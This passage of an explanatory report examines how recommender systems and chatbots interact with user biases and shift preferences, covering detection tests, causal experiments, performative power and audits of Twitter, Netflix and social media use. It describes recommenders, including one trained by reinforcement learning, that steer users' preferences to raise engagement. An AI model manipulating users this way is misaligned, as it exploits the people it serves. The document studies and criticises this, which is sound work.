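With confirmation bias, what a user perceives depends on what he already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' version, he notices every success, but the surer he is that an option works, the less likely he is to notice when it fails. In one of their simulations, a user who first thinks an option works two times in three notices 11 per cent of its failures. After ten results that look like successes, he thinks it works 92 per cent of the time and notices fewer than 1 per cent of its failures.

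Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has some chance of staying with an inferior option for ever, unless he starts out thinking that one of the others might well be almost perfect. They call this the confirmation trap. An unbiased user makes fewer mistakes as he learns, but a trapped user keeps losing the same amount on average with every choice. In a simulation with four options that succeeded 50, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, users began by favouring the first. After 1,000 choices, the biased users had lost 17 times as much as the unbiased ones.

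The trap is permanent because of the strong assumption that the chance of noticing a failure shrinks towards zero as confidence grows. Someone who still noticed one failure in twenty, however confident they became, would eventually try something else.

### Making an option fail on purpose

An observer who can change the outcomes can detect this bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly and seeing whether he gives it up. Suppose he starts out thinking it works 83 per cent of the time. After 16 failures in a row, an unbiased user lowers his estimate to 23 per cent and will probably switch. A user who mistakes all 16 for successes raises his to 95 per cent and carries on. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough at the start and his bias is strong enough, a test of this kind can be as accurate as the observer likes.

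The same test may not reveal a static bias. Someone who notices every failure but misses some successes will recognise a forced failure, and so will the unbiased user he resembles, so they react in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that forced failures can never tell the two apart.

The man with the spreadsheets differs because he would mistake half of the forced failures for successes, while the unbiased woman would mistake none. If the thorough setting failed every time, his estimate of its success rate would drift from 80 towards 50 per cent, and hers towards zero. Both would eventually switch to the quick setting, which they think works 60 per cent of the time, but she would tend to switch sooner. In principle, one could therefore tell the two apart by forcing failures, but not just by watching them. Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how many failures this would take, and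 they list the best test for such users as an open problem.

They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from a user's choices alone. Their proof that an observer can't detect a bias this way depends on finding fixed success rates that would give an unbiased user the same perceptions. A user with confirmation bias perceives outcomes differently as his confidence changes, so his choices might reveal the bias.

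### Would such a test be acceptable?

The test puts people through real failures, and most of them may have no bias. Biechy and colleagues compare a version in which users can switch options at any time with one in which they must stay with the failing option. The figures below are for detecting a very strong confirmation bias.

| Accuracy of the test | Failures for an unbiased user who may switch | Failures for an unbiased user who must stay |
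|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| 95% | 9.6 | 16.1 |

A biased user who is free to switch does worse than the unbiased one, because he keeps choosing the option that fails. The test of such a user took 27 rounds to reach 95 per cent accuracy. When the bias was weak enough, the test didn't reach that accuracy even in 600 rounds.

Even a test that is 95 per cent accurate can wrongly label many users as biased if the bias is uncommon. Suppose that one user in ten has the bias and that the test is wrong 5 per cent of the time for both groups. Among 1,000 users, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 who have the bias and wrongly label 45 of the other 900, so about a third of those it labelled biased would not have the bias.

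Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that users might lose trust or leave. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. That seems right, since a chatbot that gave somebody wrong tax advice to study them would do the kind of harm the test is supposed to prevent. They would allow low-stakes tests that users have agreed to, with evidence the users can verify. A chatbot might offer a short quiz on its own past answers, some of them wrong, and show the correct ones at the end. But the people who accept are probably those who already suspect that they trust the chatbot too much.

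Finding a bias also doesn't correct it. A user who persists after several failures may be right to, because he may know that the option usually works and that he has had bad luck. All the results so far come from mathematics and simulations, including a few with a small language model, and Biechy and colleagues haven't tried the test on people.

### What a company can't see

A system trained only on what users choose will treat the man and the woman with the spreadsheets alike, because their records follow the same pattern. Offering people the setting they pick most often suits the woman. But under the stronger bias, which reverses a user's ranking, the same policy would keep giving the man repairs that fail four times in five. The company would preserve his bias without anyone there knowing he had one, and a charity with the same data would do the same. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly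 point out that a browser plug-in that reorders a feed for the user's benefit would still have to favour whatever the user engages with most.

Ratings don't solve the problem. Biechy and colleagues' proof covers the outcomes users perceive as well as their choices, so if both people honestly rate every repair, their ratings also follow the same pattern. He gives a thumbs up to half of the repairs that failed.

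Checking whether the repairs worked would help. In the simulations, an observer who saw the real outcomes could gradually tell biased users from unbiased ones. A chatbot company can check outcomes for some tasks, for example by running the code its chatbot has written or verifying its arithmetic, but hardly for advice about a marriage or a business plan. It can also compare many users of the same product. If the quick setting fails most people, someone who keeps choosing it is more likely to be mistaken about it. Biechy and colleagues think this comparison might identify most biased users, leaving only the doubtful cases to test. It works only if the company can assume that the setting succeeds about equally often for everyone.

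A company that earns money from the mistake has little reason to pay for these checks. Lange sees a possible problem of loyalty only once a developer knows how its measure of satisfaction fails, so a company that never checks can keep earning from the bias without reaching that point.

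## How can a system's own effect on preferences be measured?

The man with the spreadsheets had a bias that his choices couldn't reveal, but what he wanted stayed the same. On a feed, people's preferences may change while the company is measuring them, partly because of the feed itself. The system chooses what someone sees, which may change what they choose later, and it then uses those later choices as evidence of their taste.

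Suppose a woman watches more cooking videos in June than in January. She may like cooking more because she has moved somewhere with a decent kitchen. Her taste may be the same, but the feed now puts cooking videos at the top of her screen. Or months of cooking videos may have given her an interest she wouldn't otherwise have had. The company's log shows the same increase in all three cases.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) explains why more data of the same kind won't separate an item's appeal from its exposure. A system uses its earlier estimate of an item's appeal to determine whether to show it, to whom, and how high up the list, so the click rate reflects both. Logs can also be missing basic facts. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a news recommender whose records give the day of each recommendation and each click, but not which came first.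 The records also hold only the latest version of each user's interest profile, so an auditor can't trace how those interests changed.

### An invented experiment

A comparison group can separate the feed's effect on preferences from other influences. Suppose a company randomly divides some of its video app's users into two groups. For three months, one group gets recommendations for cooking videos, while the other has to search for videos. Everyone rates their interest in cooking from 0 to 10 at the start and end of this period. The company then stops the first group's recommendations too, and everyone rates their interest again three months later.

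| | Start | After three months | Three months after recommendations stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recommendations | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Without recommendations | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The induced preference shift is the part of the change that would not have happened without the system:

(5.0 − 4.0) − (4.3 − 4.0) = 0.7.

The second group's rise of 0.3 comes from other influences, such as a popular cooking contest on television. Without that group, the company would credit its recommendations with the whole rise of 1.0 instead of 0.7. Three months after the recommendations stop, the gap between the groups is 0.2, so 0.5 of the shift was temporary. A company that had paid to create the new interest would keep less than a third of it after it stopped paying.

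By the same subtraction, a feed that keeps people's interest at 4.0 when it would otherwise have fallen to 3.0 has caused a shift of 1.0. To find out whether a product preserves its users' biases, researchers would need to use the same design but measure users' errors instead of their interest in cooking.

The average shift can hide differences between users. If the feed raised interest by 2 in half of the first group and lowered it by 0.6 in the other half, the average shift would still be 0.7.

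*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a comparable experiment with real users, who talked to an AI every day for a month. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent. Among those assigned other topics, it fell from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent. The difference between these changes is 12.8 percentage points. The two groups started far apart, which makes simple subtraction less reliable, but the difference remained clear after the researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences. Both groups used an AI, so the comparison shows the effect of talking about personal topics, not of using an AI at all. It also covers only the change between day 1 and day 28, so it corresponds to the 0.7 above, not the 0.2.

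### What could still mislead

People dropping out can distort the measurement. Suppose the recommendations don't change anyone's taste, but the 20 least interested people in a group of 100 get tired of cooking videos and leave. If those 20 had an average interest of 2.0 and the other 80 average 4.5, the company sees the average rise from 4.0 to 4.5 even though nobody's interest has changed. It can avoid this error by comparing each person's interest with their own starting level. But that comparison misses any decline among the people who left, so the researchers should try to question them too.

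The groups may influence each other. Someone who gets the recommendations may cook for a friend who doesn't, and the friend may become interested too. If this accounts for 0.2 of the second group's rise, the recommendations have shifted the first group by 0.9. Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole towns or circles of friends to the same group, though they then have fewer independent units to compare.

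Asking people three times about cooking may make them think about it more. If this effect is the same in both groups, it cancels out in the subtraction. But the questions may also make the first group pay more attention to the recommendations, which wouldn't cancel out. Questioning some users only at the end would partly check for this.

Three months may be too short, because a taste can take a year to form. The 0.2 that is left after another three months may also fade. The experiment shows how much of the shift lasted until the final survey, but not that the shift is permanent.

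Another difficulty arises when researchers measure what people watch instead of asking them what they like. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which describes a field experiment involving celebrity videos, points out that an intervention also gives the platform new information about a user. The researchers expected the largest effects among people who were already getting a moderate share of celebrity videos, because the platform had some evidence of their interest but was still uncertain about it. If these people then see and watch more celebrity videos, the platform may have discovered a taste they already had rather than changed it.

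### Getting more out of ordinary logs

Companies can't run a long experiment for every change, but many systems already choose what to show partly at random. Suppose a feed shows cooking to fans of cooking 90 per cent of the time and football the other 10 per cent, and does the reverse for everyone else. Eighty per cent of the fans come back the next day whatever they see, as do 40 per cent of the others. If the two groups are the same size, 76 per cent of the people who saw cooking come back, compared with 44 per cent of those who saw football. Cooking seems to bring people back, although it has no effect. If the company had recorded the odds of each choice, it could compare people who faced the same odds, and the difference would disappear.

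*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) develops this idea by proposing that companies log what the system could have shown as well as what it did show, with the relative probability of each. The paper proves that these records are enough to estimate average effects, even if something the company can't observe influences both users' preferences and the options the system considers. Companies could often obtain the records without further contact with users, for example from a recommender's lists of candidates or from the probabilities a language model assigns to each piece of text. They would still need to measure a suitable outcome, because recording only the next click would not show the effect on users' lasting tastes.

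Outsiders rarely have even this much. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used an existing measure, Barrier-to-Exit, to try to tell from public data whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder for people to change their preferences. The measure uses a reader's ratings to score how much he favours a kind of book in each period, and sets limits two standard deviations above and below his recent average. For example, a reader's score for thrillers might average 10, with limits of 14 and 6, held fixed here for simplicity. If his score goes above 14, then passes through 12, 10 and 8 before dropping below 6, his Barrier-to-Exit is 12 + 10 + 8 = 30. The more he has to rate between the limits before his change of taste registers, the higher the barrier.

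Rystrøm found a highly significant rise in this barrier between 1998 and 2018, after allowing for how active people were. But the analysis covers only 50,626 of about 15 million users, because the measure exists only for people who rated many books and whose scores crossed both limits. It therefore leaves out anyone who was unable to change their preferences. The study also has no comparison group of readers without Amazon's recommendations, so the rise may reflect changes in publishing, in who posts ratings or in how people rate. Rystrøm also warns of biased sampling and questions what the measure captures.

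### Predicting a shift before launch

All these methods measure a system's effect after people have used it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict, before a company launches a recommender, how it would change users' preferences.

The first step is to learn from past logs how preferences move. The log records which items each user saw and which one he chose. A neural network reads this history and estimates his current preferences. The researchers can't check the estimate directly, so they assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices:

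chance of choosing item *x* ∝ exp(*β* × *u*·*x*).

Here *u*·*x* measures how well the item matches the user's preferences *u*, and *β* measures how consistently they pick the best match. The network learns by adjusting its estimates until the choices predicted from them resemble the real ones.

The second step simulates the new recommender. The recommender offers a list of items, the network predicts which the user would choose, and the program adds the predicted choice to his history. Repeating this many times gives a range of ways his preferences might change.

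The third step compares the predicted preferences with two baselines that the researchers consider reasonably safe. One is the preferences the user started with, and the other is the preferences he would have developed if the recommender had shown him items at random. To measure the distance from a baseline, the researchers calculate how much more he values the items he chooses than he would have with the baseline preferences, and add up the differences over time. If each rating in the cooking experiment were the value of a cooking video, the distance from the first baseline for one video after three months would be 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0. If people with random recommendations ended up at 4.3, the distance from the second would be 5.0 − 4.3 = 0.7.

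The last step is to train the recommender with a penalty for these distances. In practice, it earns

*r*(current) + *ν*₁ × *r*(initial) + *ν*₂ × *r*(random),

where each *r* is the value of the user's choices according to one set of preferences, and *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ set the weight of the two baselines. A recommender that persuades someone to love what he used to dislike gains on the first term but loses on the others.

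Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They designed these users to choose less randomly if their preferences moved to certain places, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving preferences there. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead moved most users' preferences to one place, and one that looked only at the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The table shows how much value users got from their choices according to each set of preferences, with the two baselines weighted equally in the penalty.

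| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The first column shows engagement, the measure a company would normally use. The recommender that plans ahead without a penalty scores highest of the four, though its users would have disliked its choices if their preferences had not changed. The penalty reduces its engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

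The researchers obtained these figures using the simulated users' true preferences, but a company would have to rely on the network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated the recommenders using these estimates, the penalised one still ranked higher, but the estimates put the unpenalised one's total at 7.2, when the true figure was 3.4. An auditor could use such a method to choose between two recommenders, but could easily underestimate how far the worse one shifts users' preferences.

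The method also depends on the rule it assumes for how users make choices. Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong rule did little damage, and that poor predictions of users' choices could reveal that the rule was wrong, though that check wouldn't catch a static bias. They acknowledge that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways, partly through their beliefs about the world, so the network might need far more data.

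No published study seems to have tested the full method on real users. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes it as a proposal for how companies should build recommenders. The paper notes that researchers can instead use an existing model of how preferences change, for instance from psychology or from studies of how people influence one another's opinions. This requires less data, but the predicted shift depends on which model they choose.

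### How far a platform can move behaviour

A regulator may want to know how much a company could change people's behaviour, whether or not it has tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this capacity as

*P* = sup over *f* of (1/*N*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))].

The sum covers all *N* users. *z*(*u*) is some current fact about user *u*, such as his daily minutes of cooking videos, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what it would be if the company took action *f*, such as changing the ranking. "dist" is the size of the difference between the two, E is its expected value, and "sup" is the largest result the company could get from any action open to it.

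Suppose a company with three users could change its ranking in only two ways. One would change their viewing by +10, −4 and +1 minutes, an average change of 5 minutes if direction is ignored. The other would add 6 minutes for each user. The company's performative power is the larger average, 6 minutes. It doesn't measure whether the change would be good for anyone.

The effect of any single action available to the company gives a minimum for *P*, because the company could have chosen that action. An investigator therefore doesn't need to know every possible action. Extending a result from individual viewers to a whole population requires assuming that viewers don't influence one another, so the spillover problem applies here too.

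Hardt and colleagues also connect this power to the choice between learning people's behaviour and steering it. They prove that steering can improve a company's predictions by at most 4*LP* compared with ordinary training on past data, where *L* is how strongly its prediction errors respond to changes in the data. So if *P* is small, the company has little reason to steer. In their model of people who adapt to an algorithm's decisions, personalisation increases a monopolist's power, and competition between two identical services can reduce that power to zero. The model fits people who make videos better than those who watch them, because it assumes that people deliberately adapt to get a favourable result.

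Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a search engine's power over what its users click. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42 per cent, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. A lower position combined with advertising or shopping boxes reduced them by 66 per cent.

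Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the experiment would have found no effect if stable preferences alone determined what people click. Google has a great deal of power over clicks, but the experiment doesn't show how much power, if any, it has over preferences. The extension made a new random choice for every search, and someone looking for a plumber presumably wanted the same thing from a plumber whichever result came first.

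### The Netflix experiment

The same distinction matters for a much larger study at Netflix. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, wanted to separate demand for films and series from the effect of recommending them. Their model gives each title a score for each user on each day:

score = match with the user's preferences + bonus if recommended + chance.

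The bonus depends on the title and on where that title appears on the home page. The model also includes the option of watching nothing on Netflix. The researchers estimated the model from 35 days of viewing by about two million users in the United States, relying on the partial randomness in Netflix's recommendations.

They then checked the model with a five-week randomised experiment, which had eight treatment arms of about one million users each. Each arm saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of a random selection of other titles. The researchers measured what share of the viewing lost by the demoted titles went to each promoted title. If the demoted titles lost 100 viewings and one promoted title gained 30, its share was 30 per cent. The model's predicted shares had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results and explained 73 per cent of the variation in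 them.

After checking the model, the researchers used it to simulate other ways of choosing recommendations. Engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches something on a given day, would fall by 16 per cent with random recommendations, by 12 per cent if everyone were shown the most popular titles, and by 4 per cent with an older kind of personalisation. The experiment supports these figures only indirectly, because no group of users had a month of random recommendations.

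In the model, recommending a Netflix title to an average user roughly triples the chance that he will watch it. But this effect accounts for only 7 per cent of the difference in the chance of watching between users who get the recommendation and an average user who doesn't. About 51 per cent arises because Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway, and 42 per cent because the people it picks respond more strongly to the recommendation. An analyst who treated the whole difference as the system's influence would badly overstate that influence.

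The study's authors all worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, except one, who was a paid contractor. They make no precise claims about whether recommendations benefit users.

The results also don't show that recommendations changed what users like. In the model, the bonus disappears once Netflix stops recommending a title. Each user's preferences in the model can change from day to day, but they are only a summary of what he has watched, used to help predict his next choice. A man who has just finished a dating show may choose another because he is in the mood for it or because his taste has changed. To tell these apart, Netflix could show every group the same kind of home page for several weeks after the experiment and see whether their choices still differed, much as Google did to find out whether people had learned to ignore ads.

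### Choosing a yardstick

Even with a perfect experiment, researchers would still have to decide which change to worry about. In the cooking example, the shift is 1.0 when measured against what people liked at the start, and 0.7 when measured against what they would have liked without recommendations.

Earlier preferences are easy to record, and some of them are fairly stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written about 22 months before, and 92 per cent agreed that the answer still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words may have made them more likely to agree. A general wish for an AI to be honest will also probably last longer than an interest in cooking videos. And people often want to change. Carroll and colleagues call using initial preferences very crude, and a system that followed them strictly would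 risk the same reward lock-in as Charlie's therapy chatbot.

Comparing people with what they would have become without the system accounts for changes in preference that would have happened anyway. But "without the system" can mean several things. Someone without a personalised feed might search for videos himself, see whatever is popular, use a rival app or go for a walk, and his interests might develop differently in each case. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare him with someone who could see and consider everything available. Since nobody can do that, they use random recommendations as an approximation. But a random feed is itself unusual, and it may put people off subjects they would have come to like.

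The right comparison also depends on the person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences from a baseline, and notes that the baseline should account for their culture and stage of development. A teenager's interests may change a lot in a year with or without a feed, so a limit that suits her father might flag changes that are normal at her age.

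Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that no such comparison can show whether a change is welcome. They argue that a system also needs to know people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy videos of strangers quarrelling but wish he didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care about how their preferences change. A woman might be happy to become interested in politics by reading about it, but not because an app had learned how to make her angry.

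By this standard, the same shift of 0.7 could be good for one user and bad for another. Recommendations might help someone who wants to learn to cook but hinder someone who is trying to spend less time on his phone. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could show people the preferences it has inferred and let them correct these, or warn them how a recommendation may affect them and ask for their consent, similar to the content warnings in film ratings. Such a warning would still require a good estimate of the effect, so knowing people's wishes doesn't replace an experiment.

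Meta-preferences are probably harder to shift than ordinary ones, but Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could try to change them too, and so obtain consent to whatever it did. A man who wishes he didn't enjoy watching quarrels may lose that wish after watching them for a year. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking people how they would like their interests to change before the experiment begins, though many will already have been using the app for years.

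## Do engagement-ranked feeds give users what they say they want?

Most people find it easier to say what they want to see today than how they would like their interests to change. Researchers have compared what people say they want with what engagement-ranked feeds show them and with how long they use those feeds. A mismatch alone doesn't prove that a company profits from a bias. The bias must also increase use, and use must fall when the bias or its trigger goes away. Most studies test only one of these conditions.

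### What ranking adds to a feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Each user then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered for every tweet whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

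The table shows the difference that ranking made, in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the newest-first tweets varied.

| Ranked tweets compared with newest-first tweets | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet picked at random would be more welcome than a newest-first one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, it would be about 45 times in 100. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD, and left him feeling worse about them, by 0.17 SD. (That feeling may not last, since experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on such attitudes over periods of up to three months.)

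Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement-based ranking than with a newest-first feed. So the ranking increased use, but users rated its selection of tweets only slightly better overall and its political tweets worse. That is what one would expect if the ranking exploited a bias. But Milli and colleagues didn't measure which tweets their participants would have clicked or lingered over, so they can't show that the unwanted tweets kept people on the site. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged about twenty tweets one by one, which is different from scrolling through a feed.

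The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had most wanted. It was bound to score best on what users wanted, but it was also less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed. This was mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. An earlier Facebook study by Agan and others found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own group.

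People may therefore still prefer agreement after reflecting on it. Someone who calmly chooses to read only their own side gets what they want, but their beliefs may still be biased when judged against the truth. The result may be partly due to the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, since the pool may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

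### Replying to what one dislikes

A later audit suggests how a feed could come to promote things its users don't value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) collected the feeds of 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024. A language model labelled each post with the values it expressed, from a standard list of 19 basic values such as tradition and caring. The researchers compared the values in each user's feed with the user's own ranking of them, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

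Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, at −0.07. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counts up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If all other engagement counted the same as a like, replies at that weight would make up about two thirds of the weighted total. Users who argue with posts they dislike may therefore be shown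 more of them.

Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. They have little data on participants' own engagement, with only 961 labelled events from 149 people. Replying to an opponent also needn't be a mistake, because some people think on reflection that bad arguments deserve an answer. A person's values are also only a rough guide to what they want from a feed. Someone who cares about tradition, for example, may visit X for the football.

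### How much use people would rather avoid

The best evidence that a bias raises engagement comes from an experiment that measured time spent on apps, regardless of content. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

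The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that for 12 minutes less. Because the reduction outlasted the payments, the researchers conclude that social media use is habit-forming.

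A second random group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most users couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they always used their apps only as much as they wanted to.

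The experiment measured the 22 minutes directly, but the 31 per cent comes from a model. In the model, using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, so overuse on one day increases use on the next. Removing the self-control problem for good would therefore reduce modelled use by 48 minutes a day, more than twice the effect of the limits. This estimate assumes that the limits removed the whole problem. If they removed only part of it, the true figure would be higher. Most of the other assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried also gave larger effects. The estimate also depends on simplifications about how demand responds and how habits fade.

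The man with 25 unwanted minutes in every 60 overuses his feed by more than this average. By the same simple formula, a company funded by advertising would break even on debiasing a user with an excess of 31 per cent if that prevented about three in ten departures.

The excess varies widely from person to person. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, puts it at under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32 per cent and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. These figures imply that the third of participants with the largest excess accounted for at least half of the unwanted time. A company could therefore lose a good deal if just that third of users learned to stop when they meant to.

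Participants predicted their own use fairly well. The control group underestimated its use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. But knowing about their bias did little to help participants until they had a tool that worked. The built-in timers on most phones let people override a limit at once, and few people use them, partly because companies put them deep in the settings.

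The estimate comes from volunteers early in the pandemic, before short videos became much more common. The surveys guided participants through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the limits more effective. Adjusting the sample to a more typical mix of Americans raises the estimate. The study also can't show how much of the excess comes from ranking, because people can overuse a newest-first feed or a web browser too.

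Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without social media. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. The payments improved participants' overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, and the limits had no statistically significant effect.

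The brief proposes a useful distinction for designers and courts. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. It is merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time on the platform. A platform could classify autoplay, for example, by asking users on Sunday whether they want it for the coming week. Allcott and colleagues say the distinction still needs more research.

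### What happens when toxic posts disappear

If a company profits from a bias, removing what triggers it should reduce that profit. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this with toxic posts, meaning those that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid a text if a program estimated that at least about three in ten people would call it toxic. This removed 7 per cent of what the group would have seen and reduced the average toxicity by 73 per cent.

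| Measure | Change per user per day | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9% |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 | −6% |
| Time on 38 related sites without hiding | +1.8 minutes | +22% |

The missing ads cost Facebook about one and a half cents per user per day, at the researchers' price of $6.72 per thousand views. Much of the lost attention seems to have gone to other social media, such as Reddit. A platform may therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals if it is the only one to clean up its feed, and might lose less if they all did so.

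The extension worked only on desktop computers, but the participants were heavy desktop users, and Twitter data showed no sign that they posted more from their phones instead. It is harder to rule out that hiding any 7 per cent of a feed would have had the same effect. The researchers reply that, in another study, reducing like-minded content on Facebook did not change how much time users spent there.

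They also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, which removed no posts from anyone's feed. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18 per cent. To find out whether people would rather avoid such posts, the researchers asked participants how much they would need to be paid to read similar ones later. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more money for a hateful post than for a neutral one. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining than its milder version.

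Toxic posts increase engagement, so a platform that hides them loses some, but only part of these posts' appeal looks like a bias. Reading one is a mistake by the reader's own standards if he can't resist a hateful quarrel and then wishes he had never seen it, but not if he enjoys a joke with swearing in it.

A second experiment casts doubt on the assumption that users gain when the platform loses. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and again hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. These users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD compared with the others', and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. This time, the researchers also hid a matching share of randomly chosen posts from another group, which had no effect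 on mental health.

The people in the filtered group became lonelier. The harm was greater for those who saw more posts from ordinary people than from large accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. The researchers suggest that the filter removed news of what people around the users were arguing about. The result is surprising and comes from a single working paper, and the users neither chose the filter nor knew what it hid. The researchers propose labelling such posts and letting users decide whether to open them, which might turn out differently.

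### Feeds built on what people say they want

A company could also tailor its recommendations to the person a user would like to be. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, researchers built recommenders that responded in real time to either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were willing to pay more.

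This result is better news for a subscription business than for one that depends on advertising. It does not show that a bias produced the extra clicks, since people may click less on demanding material they are glad to have. The comparison may also slightly favour the ideal recommender, because it tries to satisfy people's reports about themselves and the researchers judged it partly by further reports. People who are willing to pay in an experiment may not renew a subscription for a year.

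At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms ask a sample of users questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" A model then predicts how other users would answer, and the platform includes the prediction in its ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention, which suggests that a company can sometimes gain by giving people more of what they say they want. The evidence for this is a consensus among specialists, not a published experiment.

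How much such a system changes depends on the weight the company gives to the survey. Suppose the man has a 10 per cent chance of replying to a quarrel and a 4 per cent chance of replying to his cousin's holiday photo. The model predicts a 20 per cent chance that he would say he wanted the quarrel and a 70 per cent chance for the photo. If *w* is the weight of the survey answer relative to a reply, the scores are

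quarrel: 0.10 + 0.20*w*,

photo: 0.04 + 0.70*w*.

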